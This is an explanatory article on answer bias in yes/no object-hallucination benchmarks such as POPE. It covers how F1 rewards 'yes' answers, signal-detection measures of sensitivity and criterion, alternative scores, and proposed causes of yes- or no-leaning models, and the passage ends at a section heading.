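# Answer bias and prompt sensitivity in yes/no benchmarks for object hallucination

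## What does a polling benchmark ask, and how is it scored?

A polling benchmark tests vision-language models, which are AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text. It consists of many short yes/no questions about whether a named object is in an image, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Software scores the answers by comparing them with labels that people have attached to the images. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure object hallucination, which is a model's false statement that an object is in an image. The best-known polling benchmark is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li, Du and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023).

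The models in that paper have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, a language model produces the text, and a connecting network converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, then align them on pairs of images and captions, and finally tune the combined model on instructions about images. The language model has therefore already learned a good deal about which things tend to go together before it is connected to the encoder. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of prior among the possible causes of hallucination, along with noisy training data and poor alignment between image and text.

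Hallucination includes more than inventing objects. A model can also get a clock's colour wrong, or describe a cup as being to the left of a plate when it is to the right. POPE tests only the simplest case, whether an object is in the image, and Li and colleagues left number, attributes and position to later work.

These mistakes matter most to people who cannot check the picture themselves. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) cited earlier research on how visually impaired people react to automatic captions. Some wanted captions that cover more of the scene and others wanted correct captions, and invented objects are an obvious concern for many in the second group. Li and colleagues added the example of a driving system that acts on false information about its surroundings.

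### Counting objects in captions

Before polling, the usual approach was to let the model write a caption and count the objects in it that the image does not contain. Rohrbach and colleagues built the standard measure of this sort, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

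One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photograph without a bench. The caption mentions three objects (the woman counts as a person) and one is absent, so CHAIRi is 0.33. CHAIRs for this single caption is 1.00. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

The formulas are simple, but matching a caption's words to objects takes several steps. Rohrbach and colleagues used MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined objects from 80 classes. Their software splits a caption into words, makes each word singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as "person". A separate rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The list of objects in the image combines the annotators' outlines with captions written by people, because neither source is complete. For instance, MSCOCO has outlines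 for dining tables but not for coffee tables, which people also call tables.

Li and colleagues tried CHAIR on five vision-language models that were new in 2023 and found that its scores varied with the wording of the instruction. They gave each model two instructions that mean much the same, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the first, 32.7% of the captions from LLaVA, an open model, contained a hallucinated object. With the second, 62.7% did, and the captions were about 40% longer. For mPLUG-Owl, another open model, the share rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. LLaVA's CHAIRi was slightly lower than MultiModal-GPT's under the first instruction and slightly higher under the second, so the ranking of the models could change too.

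Caption length explains part of this. A single invented object marks a whole caption as hallucinated, so extra text can raise CHAIRs but never lower it. InstructBLIP, which had the lowest rates of the five, wrote captions less than a tenth as long as LLaVA's under the second instruction. But length does not explain all of it, since MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest captions under that instruction and its hallucination rate was still about half of LLaVA's on both versions of the measure.

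The other complaint was about the matching rules, which were hand-written for older captioning systems. Li and colleagues expected them to miss or misclassify objects in the wordier output of newer models. A yes/no question avoids most of this trouble because the tester chooses the object, the length of the answer hardly matters, and the software only has to find a "yes" or a "no". In their comparison of four wordings on LLaVA, the polling score also varied less than CHAIRi did.

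### Building POPE

The usual version of POPE uses 500 images that Li and colleagues drew at random from the MSCOCO validation set. Each image has at least three labelled objects according to *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), a later check of the benchmark's labels, though Li and colleagues wrote "more than 3" in their 2023 paper. Each image has six questions, three about objects labelled as present and three about objects from MSCOCO's 80 classes that are not labelled in that image. MSCOCO's annotators checked every image for all 80 classes, so POPE counts an unlabelled object as absent, which is sound as long as the annotators overlooked nothing.

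All questions follow the template "Is there a(n) [object] in the image?", and a program fills in the object. In the copy of POPE on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the questions for the first image cover a snowboard, a person and skis, which are present, and a backpack, a car and a dog, which are absent. The automatic filling leaves some errors. One question reads "Is there a skis in the image?", and a question about an umbrella ends "in the imange".

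The present objects come from the labels. The tester chooses the absent ones by negative sampling, for which POPE has three rules. Random sampling picks three absent objects by chance. Popular sampling picks the three absent objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset. Adversarial sampling picks the three absent objects that most often appear together with the present ones, which might include skis if the picture shows a snowboard. Li and colleagues chose the last two rules because the models they had studied mostly hallucinated common objects and objects that often appear with those in the image.

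Each rule gives one question set, or split, of 3,000 questions, half with the answer "yes" and half with the answer "no". The three splits total 9,000 questions, but they share their images and their "yes" questions. The benchmark therefore has only 1,500 different questions about present objects, and each counts three times in an average over the splits. Because the "yes" questions are shared, any difference between a model's scores on two splits comes almost entirely from its answers about absent objects.

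### From answers to scores

Every answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the object is present and whether the model answers "yes". The counts below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023 used throughout research on this subject. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, tested a compressed version, small enough for a laptop's graphics card, on the adversarial split.

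| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 1,174 (true yes) | 326 (false no) | 1,500 |
| Object absent | 182 (false yes) | 1,318 (true no) | 1,500 |
| Total | 1,356 | 1,644 | 3,000 |

A false yes is a hallucination in the sense of the test. A false no is a missed object. POPE reports five measures, and the false-yes rate is a useful sixth:

| Measure | Definition | LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial split |
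|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers ÷ all questions | 2,492 ÷ 3,000 = 83.1% |
| Precision | true yes ÷ all "yes" answers | 1,174 ÷ 1,356 = 86.6% |
| Recall, or hit rate | true yes ÷ all present objects | 1,174 ÷ 1,500 = 78.3% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 82.2% |
| Yes-rate | all "yes" answers ÷ all questions | 1,356 ÷ 3,000 = 45.2% |
| False-yes rate | false yes ÷ all absent objects | 182 ÷ 1,500 = 12.1% |

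Li and colleagues made F1 the main score. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot make up for very poor precision with perfect recall. In terms of the four groups,

F1 = 2 × true yes ÷ (2 × true yes + false yes + false no).

The formula gives equal weight to false yeses and missed objects. In the example, 326 of the model's 508 errors were missed objects, so nearly two thirds of the errors that lower this hallucination score are not hallucinations. Correct "no" answers about absent objects do not appear in the formula, but they affect the score indirectly because each one is a false yes avoided.

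Because every split has as many absent objects as present ones, two numbers are enough to fix all the others. If h is the hit rate and f the false-yes rate, then

accuracy = (1 + h − f) ÷ 2

precision = h ÷ (h + f)

F1 = 2h ÷ (1 + h + f)

yes-rate = (h + f) ÷ 2.

A perfect model has h = 1 and f = 0, so its yes-rate is 50%. A model that misses objects as often as it invents them also has a yes-rate of 50%, however many errors it makes. Li and colleagues reported the yes-rate as background to the other figures, and it showed that three of their five models answered "yes" to nearly everything.

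Recall is the share of "yes" questions that a model answers correctly, and precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. The POPE paper describes precision and recall differently, as the shares of correct answers to "yes" questions and to "no" questions, respectively, but its figures fit these standard definitions. On the random split, InstructBLIP's recall of 93.9% and yes-rate of 55.2% imply a precision of 85.1%, which matches the reported value.

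Other papers have changed how the scores are calculated. In *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2024) moved the test to audio and computed precision, recall and F1 for the answer "no", arguing that the questions about absent sounds are the ones that test for hallucination. On their random split, Qwen-Audio-Chat-7B had an F1 of 46.4% when it always gave its most probable answer. The model's published rates imply an F1 of about 74% under POPE's convention. Because the conventions differ, the 46.4% figure is not directly comparable with a POPE score.

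### The spread of the format

POPE needs a list of the objects in each image, which can come from people or from software. Li and colleagues also built versions with SEEM, a program that divides an image into labelled regions, for images from two other collections, A-OKVQA and GQA. Many later papers use both collections together with MSCOCO. For example, *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (Fieback, Balar and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 images from each collection and six questions per image in each split, for a total of 27,000 questions.

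*H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) keeps the yes/no form but follows questions about an object with questions about its colour, material or shape. It also includes a harder way of choosing false attributes, which takes them from something else in the same picture. For example, if the tree is green, a question might be "Is the road sign green?" InstructBLIP 7B correctly answered 85.8% of the questions about objects in the random setting and 72.2% of those about attributes.

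For video, *MESH* (2025) has yes/no questions, such as "Is a bottle present in this video?", and multiple-choice questions. In *3D-GRAND*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made 3D-POPE from scans of indoor scenes. Indoor scenes have so many objects in common that the original adversarial rule would have picked much the same ones as the popular rule, so they had to change it. 3D-POPE is still in use, for instance in *3D-VCD* (2026).

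The original POPE is still routinely used in research on hallucination. Neuhaus and Hein called it a standard benchmark in 2025, and papers that propose ways to reduce hallucination have continued to report results on it. *SDCD* (2026), from January, uses POPE as its "core benchmark" for object hallucination, and *Beyond Logits* (2026), from November, reports results on all three of its image collections. *To See or To Please* (2026) ran nine newer models on POPE to confirm that its setup gave normal results, and their accuracy ranged from 79.5% for Pixtral-12B to 88.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

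*POPE* does not always refer to the same test. *To See or To Please* used 200 questions from each split, *ESC* (2026) used the 9,000 on MSCOCO, and *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026) used the 27,000 on all three collections. *Mask What Matters* (2026) replaced the MSCOCO labels with the corrected ones from *RePOPE*. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) added its own similar set of questions on Pascal VOC images, with one present and three absent objects per image. A perfect model would answer "yes" to only a quarter of those questions, so the short formulas above do not apply. The wording of the question can also differ. The template on EvalScope's *POPE* page, which documents the benchmark for users of an evaluation toolkit, has a second sentence telling the model to answer yes or no without an explanation.

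## How does a leaning towards "yes" or "no" change the score?

A program that answers "yes" to every POPE question without looking at the images gets an F1 of 66.7%. It says "yes" to all the present objects and all the absent ones, so the hit rate h and the false-yes rate f are both 1, and the F1 formula, 2h ÷ (1 + h + f), gives 2 ÷ 3. More generally, a program that ignores the images and says "yes" to a random share p of the questions has h = f = p, so its F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + 2p).

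| Share of "yes" answers | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (always "yes") | 50% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 50% | 60.0% |
| 50% (a fair coin) | 50% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 0% (always "no") | 50% | 0% |

None of these programs knows anything about the images, and accuracy is the same for all of them. F1 ranges from zero to two thirds depending only on how often the program says "yes". (If it never does, precision is zero divided by zero, but the version of the formula that uses counts still gives an F1 of zero.)

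Three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023 were close to the top row. LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl and MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to between 95% and 100% of the questions, and their F1 scores on the three splits ranged from 66.7% to 68.7%. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to all 3,000 questions in both the popular and adversarial splits. Li and colleagues noticed the yes-rates and called these models overconfident, but a reader who saw only the F1 column could easily take 67% for a mediocre result, when a model with no skill can get that score by always answering "yes".

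The floor can even make F1 rank models in the wrong order. On the adversarial split of the version of POPE labelled by the segmentation program SEEM, LLaVA had an F1 of 66.4% and MiniGPT-4 had 62.7%. But LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.4% of the questions, and its accuracy was 49.8%, slightly below chance, compared with 61.9% for MiniGPT-4.

A leaning towards "yes" also weakens one of the arguments for polling. Li and colleagues supported their claim that POPE is stable by asking LLaVA the question in four wordings, which gave F1 scores between 66.7% and 68.7%. But LLaVA was already answering "yes" almost every time with the standard wording. A model that does this will score about 67% however the question is phrased, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal any instability.

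### Why F1 favours "yes" in better models too

The asymmetry does not disappear when a model can see. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, F1 can also be written as

F1 = h ÷ (h + e),

where e is the share of all questions answered wrongly. If two models make the same number of mistakes, the one with the higher hit rate gets the higher F1. Take a model that finds 95% of present objects and accepts 25% of absent ones, and another that finds 75% and accepts 5%. Both are right 85% of the time, but the first has an F1 of 86.4% and the second 83.3%. For a benchmark of hallucination this is an odd preference, because the first model hallucinates five times as often.

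In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) worked out how far F1 favours "yes". The denominator of F1 is the number of "yes" answers plus the number of present objects. Changing one answer from "no" to "yes" therefore adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2s to the numerator, where s is the probability that the object is present. This raises F1 whenever s is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 90%, a model with accurate probabilities can raise its score by answering "yes" whenever s is above 45%, and at 70% the cut-off falls to 35%. The cut-off can never be above 50%, the best cut-off for accuracy. For a model with no information, s is 50% on every question, which is always above the cut-off, so the best policy is to say "yes" every time.

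Calculating F1 for the answer "no" reverses the preference, so that always saying "no" earns the 66.7%. The two F1 scores can differ widely. *VisER* (2026) asked vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE's question about objects from their own captions, half of them real and half hallucinated. Accuracy was 67.8%, and F1 for the hallucinated objects was 54.8%. These figures imply that the same answers would have an F1 of about 75% if it were calculated for "yes", as in POPE.

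### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists encountered answer bias long before vision-language models existed. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a complaint from 1949 that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was puzzling until people realized that some radiologists needed less evidence than others to report a disease. Signal detection theory separates this readiness to say "yes" from the ability to tell X-rays that show disease from those that don't.

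The theory assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence and that the responder says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. Questions about present objects produce more evidence on average, but the amounts vary and the two distributions overlap. In a vision-language model, the yes/no margin can play the part of the evidence. This is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", before the software settles on an answer. Two numbers then describe the responder:

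sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84.1%) is 1 and z(97.7%) is 2. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, and a d′ of 0 means that the responder cannot tell present from absent. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages. A negative c indicates a yes-bias, and a positive c indicates a no-bias.

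In Stanislaw and Todorov's example the average evidence is 0 for absent signals and 2 for present ones, and the threshold is at 0.5. The hit rate is then 93.3% and the false-yes rate 30.9%, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5. Moving the threshold while leaving everything else alone gives the following scores:

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-yes rate | Yes-rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
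| −1.0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| −0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 62.1% | 81.2% | 83.3% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| +0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 37.9% | 81.2% | 78.7% |
| +1.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 26.1% | 73.9% | 65.7% |

A leaning towards "yes" lowers accuracy as much as an equal leaning towards "no". F1 falls by about 5 points at a criterion of −1 (a yes-bias) and by about 18 at +1 (a no-bias). F1 peaks at 84.4% at a criterion of roughly −0.16, the slight yes-bias that Lipton and colleagues' rule predicts.

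Researchers now use the same formulas for AI models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to the question of when a language model should act. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies them to yes/no answers about whether two photographs show the same individual animal. For an unbiased responder, the paper equates a d′ of 1 with 69% accuracy, a d′ of 2 with 84%, and a d′ of 3 with 93%.

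This separation holds only if both distributions of evidence are normal and have the same standard deviation. The second assumption is the more doubtful one. If either fails, d′ changes with the threshold even if the overlap between the distributions does not. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes/no answers alone are not enough to test these assumptions. Any hit rate and false-yes rate strictly between 0% and 100% correspond to exactly one d′ and one c, so the formulas fit perfectly whether or not the assumptions hold. Testing them requires graded answers. Using accuracy instead does not avoid the need for assumptions. The psychologist Swets argued in 1986 that every way of scoring such data implies some model of how the responder decides.

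Some evidence suggests that the separation holds reasonably well in language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) had text-only models judge whether a text was written by AI, after telling them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were. If the theory is right, this should move the criterion but not sensitivity (d′). In 14 comparisons, the models gave a usable mix of answers under both conditions. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three, with an average change in d′ of 0.10. In many of the other comparisons, a model gave nearly every text the same answer, which makes those results much less informative.

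Extreme answer rates also break the formulas, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common fix, the loglinear correction described by Stanislaw and Todorov, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false yeses and 1 to the number of questions of each kind. This makes the calculation possible but adds no information about the model. LLaVA's 2023 result on the random split gives a d′ of about 1.5, which looks respectable for a model with 54% accuracy. But that value rests on three missed objects out of 1,500, and three more would have lowered it to about 1.3. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had the same problem with hit rates near the ceiling, where both d′ and c depended on the false-alarm rate alone and could no longer separate ability from bias.

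### Two models with the same F1

Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 open models on POPE in 2025. With the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B had the highest average F1, POPE's main score, at 90.1%, and Ovis2-8B came second at 90.0%. Averaged over the three splits, InternVL2.5-26B recognised 1,402 of the 1,500 present objects and wrongly accepted 217 of the 1,500 absent ones, while Ovis2-8B recognised 1,290 and wrongly accepted 76. Their F1 scores were nearly equal even though InternVL2.5-26B asserted absent objects almost three times as often.

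For InternVL2.5-26B the hit rate is 93.5% and the false-yes rate 14.4%, so

d′ = 1.51 − (−1.06) = 2.57

c = −½ × (1.51 − 1.06) = −0.23.

For Ovis2-8B they are 86.0% and 5.1%, so

d′ = 1.08 − (−1.64) = 2.72

c = −½ × (1.08 − 1.64) = +0.28.

Ovis2-8B is slightly better at telling present objects from absent ones, and the two models lean in opposite directions. The 0.15 gap in sensitivity could be partly luck, since its standard error would be roughly 0.08 if all the questions were independent. The gap in criterion, which measures the lean, is about 0.5, more than ten times its standard error.

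Even the order of the top two depends on a detail of the arithmetic. The published figures are averages of three F1 scores, one for each split. Averaging the answers first and calculating F1 once gives 89.9% for InternVL2.5-26B and 90.0% for Ovis2-8B, which reverses their places. (Correcting the labels changes the ranking much more.)

The separate splits show the effect of the criterion more clearly:

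| Split | Model | False-yes rate | Yes-rate | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | InternVL2.5-26B | 4.0% | 48.7% | 94.7% | 3.26 | +0.12 |
| Random | Ovis2-8B | 1.5% | 43.7% | 91.7% | 3.26 | +0.55 |
| Popular | InternVL2.5-26B | 15.3% | 54.4% | 89.6% | 2.54 | −0.24 |
| Popular | Ovis2-8B | 4.9% | 45.5% | 90.1% | 2.73 | +0.29 |
| Adversarial | InternVL2.5-26B | 24.1% | 58.8% | 85.9% | 2.22 | −0.40 |
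| Adversarial | Ovis2-8B | 8.8% | 47.4% | 88.3% | 2.43 | +0.14 |

On the random split, InternVL2.5-26B and Ovis2-8B have the same sensitivity (d′), but they rank first and ninth of the 17 models by F1. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, the whole three-point gap in F1 comes from a difference in how much evidence each model needs to answer "yes".

### What the yes-rate shows

The yes-rate is the usual check for bias. On a balanced test, its difference from 50% is the number of false yeses minus the number of missed objects, divided by the number of questions. InternVL2.5-26B has 119 more false yeses than missed objects per 3,000 questions, so its average yes-rate is 54.0%.

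A model can therefore have a yes-rate near 50% and still make many errors. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, another model in the same comparison, had a yes-rate of 49.7% but made about 321 errors per 3,000 questions, more than InternVL2.5-26B (315) or Ovis2-8B (286).

*HallusionBench* (2023), a benchmark of visual illusions and misleading images, uses two related measures. The first is the yes-rate minus the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", which also works on unbalanced tests. The second is the share of wrong answers that were "yes", where about 50% means no bias. On POPE, this share is 69% for InternVL2.5-26B and 27% for Ovis2-8B. It also doesn't show the total number of errors.

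A yes-rate away from 50% does not prove bias either. InternVL2.5-26B's yes-rate rises from 48.7% on the random split to 58.8% on the adversarial split, although the model and its answers about present objects are the same, because the absent objects are harder to reject. The criterion, c, also shifts, from +0.12 to −0.40, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, and harder absent objects pull that midpoint up. An evaluator would therefore report a slight no-bias from the random split alone but a clear yes-bias from the adversarial split alone. Comparing models on the same questions is safer. On every split, InternVL2.5-26B's criterion is 0.43 to 0.54 below Ovis2-8B's.

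Two 2026 results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split show that the set-up matters too. Jayakumar and Thilak ran the compressed version and found a yes-rate of 45.2%, while Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, reported 57.9%. The same model appears to lean towards "no" in one paper and towards "yes" in the other. Their figures imply almost identical sensitivity (d′ of 1.95 and 1.94), but the criterion moves from +0.19 to −0.32. On the other two splits, the values of d′ differ by about 0.1. The two groups therefore seem to have measured the same ability with different thresholds, and a figure for the bias of LLaVA-1.5-7B means little without a description of how the model was run. *Represented but misread* came to a similar view of text models, that the criterion depends on the model and the prompt together.

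### Other ways to score the answers

The simplest remedy is to publish the hit rate and the false-yes rate side by side. Every other POPE measure can be calculated from these two, and sometimes they are enough to show which model did better. Ovis2-8B, for instance, has more hits and fewer false yeses than InternVL2.5-38B, so it did better whichever error matters more. But the two rates alone can't rank Ovis2-8B against InternVL2.5-26B. Over 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones, InternVL2.5-26B has 112 more hits and 141 more false yeses. It is the better choice only if missing an object is at least 1.26 times as bad as a false yes, which depends on how the model will be used.

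Another option is to rescale accuracy so that chance is zero, as *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) does for radiology questions. With two possible answers, the corrected score is h − f. Every program in the first table of this section scores zero, whether it always says "yes", always says "no" or tosses a coin. But the corrected score depends on the criterion as well as sensitivity. In the example with a fixed d′ of 2, it falls from 68% to 48% as the threshold moves one unit in either direction.

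Threshold-free measures summarize performance across all possible cut-offs. The evaluator records the yes/no margin for each question and plots the hit rate against the false-yes rate at every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen present object has a larger margin than a randomly chosen absent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the same amount to every margin changes the yes-rate but not the area. Unlike d′, the area does not assume normal distributions. The same radiology study uses it as its main score.

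Usable margins are hard to get in practice. Some services return only text, and a reasoning model's first word is part of its chain of thought, not its answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) had to leave DeepSeek-R1-7B out of this part of its analysis for the second reason. Very confident models can also produce ties. *CLOSE* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B's probability of "yes" was often so close to 1 that it rounded to exactly 1 in single precision, and the evaluators had to store more digits to tell the questions apart.

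A more basic objection to the area under the curve is that people who use a model get its answers at its actual threshold. A model could rank the questions almost perfectly and still answer "yes" to all of them, giving it an excellent area under the curve but a false-yes rate of 100%. The area describes what the model could do with a better threshold, which is more useful to a developer who can change the threshold than to anyone else.

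Paired accuracy requires a test whose questions come in pairs, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. *MME* (2023), a general benchmark for vision-language models, introduced a score of this kind called "accuracy+", with two questions about each image. A model that always says "yes" or always says "no" gets exactly one question in each pair right, so it scores zero. Guessing at random with equal odds scores 25% on average.

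The effect is dramatic on Winoground, a test in which captions differ only in word order. Chan and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether such captions matched an image, and it said "yes" 95.4% of the time. Its ordinary accuracy was 53.4% and its paired accuracy 7.4%. The second number makes the failure much harder to miss, but it contains less new information than it seems to. For any set of such pairs,

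paired accuracy = 2 × accuracy − 1 + share of pairs with both answers wrong.

If a model never gets both questions in a pair wrong, its paired accuracy is twice its ordinary accuracy minus 100%. Here that gives 6.8% (2 × 53.4% − 100%), about 0.6 points below the actual paired score. A model with a strong bias rarely gets both questions wrong, so its paired accuracy is little more than its ordinary accuracy on a stricter scale.

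The formula also explains why random guessing beats LLaVA-1.5-7B on Winoground, even though the model has at least a little information about the images. Random guessing gets both answers wrong in a quarter of the pairs, and that alone gives it a score of 25%. A low paired score can result from poor perception of the images or from a strong bias, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The measure also can't be applied directly to old POPE results because, as Chan and colleagues note, POPE does not group its questions into pairs. The three "yes" and three "no" questions about each image allow nine pairings, and POPE provides no basis for choosing among them.

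## Why do models lean towards one answer?

Researchers have proposed four main causes of answer bias. Training questions may mostly have the answer "yes", later tuning may reward agreement, the language model may treat the named object as likely whatever the image shows, and the model may give too much attention to parts of the input that are irrelevant to the question. These causes can also work together. For instance, training sets a model's attention weights, so one-sided training data could bias answers partly by making attention uneven.

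A full explanation must also cover models that lean towards "no". Many of the open models in Neuhaus and Hein's 2025 comparison, including Ovis2-8B, answered "no" more often than "yes" on POPE.

### One-sided training questions

In instruction tuning, a model is trained on instructions about images. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) notes that most models of the time had learned only from "positive" instructions, which fit the image. A model trained this way has little chance to learn when "no" is the right answer. *CIEM* (2023) gives much the same explanation.

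Liu and colleagues tested the idea by tuning a model on different proportions of positive and negative instructions. They had GPT-4 write the negative ones, which were about absent objects, wrong attributes and false facts. With only positive examples, the model answered every positive question correctly but under 10% of the negative ones. With only negative examples, it answered 10% of the positive questions correctly and at least 90% of the negative ones. With an equal mix, it answered 92% of the positive questions correctly and at least 80% of the negative ones.

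This is the most direct evidence for the training-data explanation, because changing the mix of positive and negative examples was enough to turn a yes-bias into a no-bias. The mix also affected more than the bias. Going from two positive examples per negative one to an equal mix lowered the score on positive questions by 3 points and raised it on negative ones by more than 20, a larger improvement than a threshold shift alone should produce.

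*Vision-Flan* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tuned 13-billion-parameter models on increasing numbers of GPT-4-written examples from the LLaVA dataset. The models answered "yes" more and more often, even when asked about absent objects. This is also an intervention, but a less specific one, because the extra examples bring a particular style and longer answers as well as additional positive instructions. Any of these could have contributed to the increase.

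The yes-rate can rise even when the training data has no yes/no questions. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,996 multiple-choice questions about position, colour, number and parts. On POPE's adversarial split, the yes-rate rose from 43.0% to 58.8% when the training used only the correct answers, and to 61.7% when it also pushed the model away from the wrong options. Every training question was about objects in the image, so the model may have learned that an object named in a question is usually there. This is a guess, since no version of the training set included questions about absent objects.

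### Tuning that rewards agreement

In surveys, people tend to agree with statements regardless of what they believe, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. A model could learn a similar bias from preference tuning, in which developers give it pairs of answers and train it to favour the one judged better. If the people or AI systems judging the answers rate agreement more highly, the model should answer "yes" more often.

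Preference tuning can also shift models towards "no". Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, made 30,000 answer pairs by asking GPT-4o to edit correct answers into wrong ones of similar length and style, for example by changing "four planes" to "six planes". They used the pairs to tune models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL families. On NaturalBench, a test with paired images and questions, the original models favoured "yes", often wrongly. The tuned models shifted towards "no", and some answered "no" more often than "yes". The shift was largest in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

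Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the shift to better perception and reasoning. But they had also balanced the "yes" and "no" answers in their data, because the original LLaVA data was mostly affirmative, so the shift could be another effect of the training mix. LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores also don't suggest a large improvement in perception. They rose from 12.7 to 14.5 on NaturalBench and fell slightly on POPE, from 85.9 to 85.4.

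In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) separates the two. Lee tried to reproduce the POPE results of four other preference-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B by adding a single constant to the untuned model's yes/no margin, chosen to match each tuned version's yes-rate. The untuned model's accuracy came within 0.79 points of each tuned version's, and between 94.1% and 99.4% of the answers were identical. On POPE, these four kinds of tuning therefore had little effect beyond what a new threshold could achieve. None of these experiments varied how much the training rewarded agreement, so they do not test that cause.

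### Expectations from language

Models can lean towards "yes" even without an image. Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, asked the questions from the GQA version of POPE without the pictures and found a high yes-rate. They concluded that the language model's yes-bias carries over to the vision-language model. However, a correlation between the answers with and without images doesn't establish where the lean began. Instruction tuning on images often changes the language model too, so a habit learned from image questions could persist when the image is missing.

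Text-only models are a better check because they have had no such training. If language alone produced the yes-bias, they should have it too, but recent ones often lean towards "no", as *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) reported for reasoning questions.

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, examined whether this lean comes from the answer's meaning or its form. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o the same questions in two formats, one requiring "yes" or "no" and the other offering two options with the same meanings. They measured the lean by subtracting accuracy on questions with a positive answer from accuracy on those with a negative answer. The difference was consistently larger in the yes/no format, so at least part of the lean comes from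 the answer's form. The lean was strongest when the model lacked the knowledge to answer. Supplying relevant text or allowing "I don't know" generally reduced it, while asking the model to reason step by step tended to increase it.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five text-only models on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question asked, for example, whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", and a yes/no version asked "Is this clause valid?" In English, all five models chose the first option less often when it was replaced by "yes", which is the opposite of acquiescence. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394 with the neutral questions and 1,249 times with the yes/no ones. In German and Polish there was no consistent pattern.

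Braun also concluded that the models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the counts support this less clearly. One version asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so "no" meant "valid". If GPT-4o had kept to its neutral answers, it would have said "no" 2,129 times, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also fell short of their neutral counts. Braun reports increases for most models because the comparison uses the neutral count for the second option. So under every English wording, the models chose the first option less often than in the neutral version. A preference for whichever option the neutral question listed first could produce the same pattern.

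Neither study found a general tendency to agree, so language models in general are unlikely to pass a yes-bias on to vision-language models. But this evidence is indirect, because Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, is older than any of the models tested in either study.

### Moving attention inside LLaVA-1.5-7B

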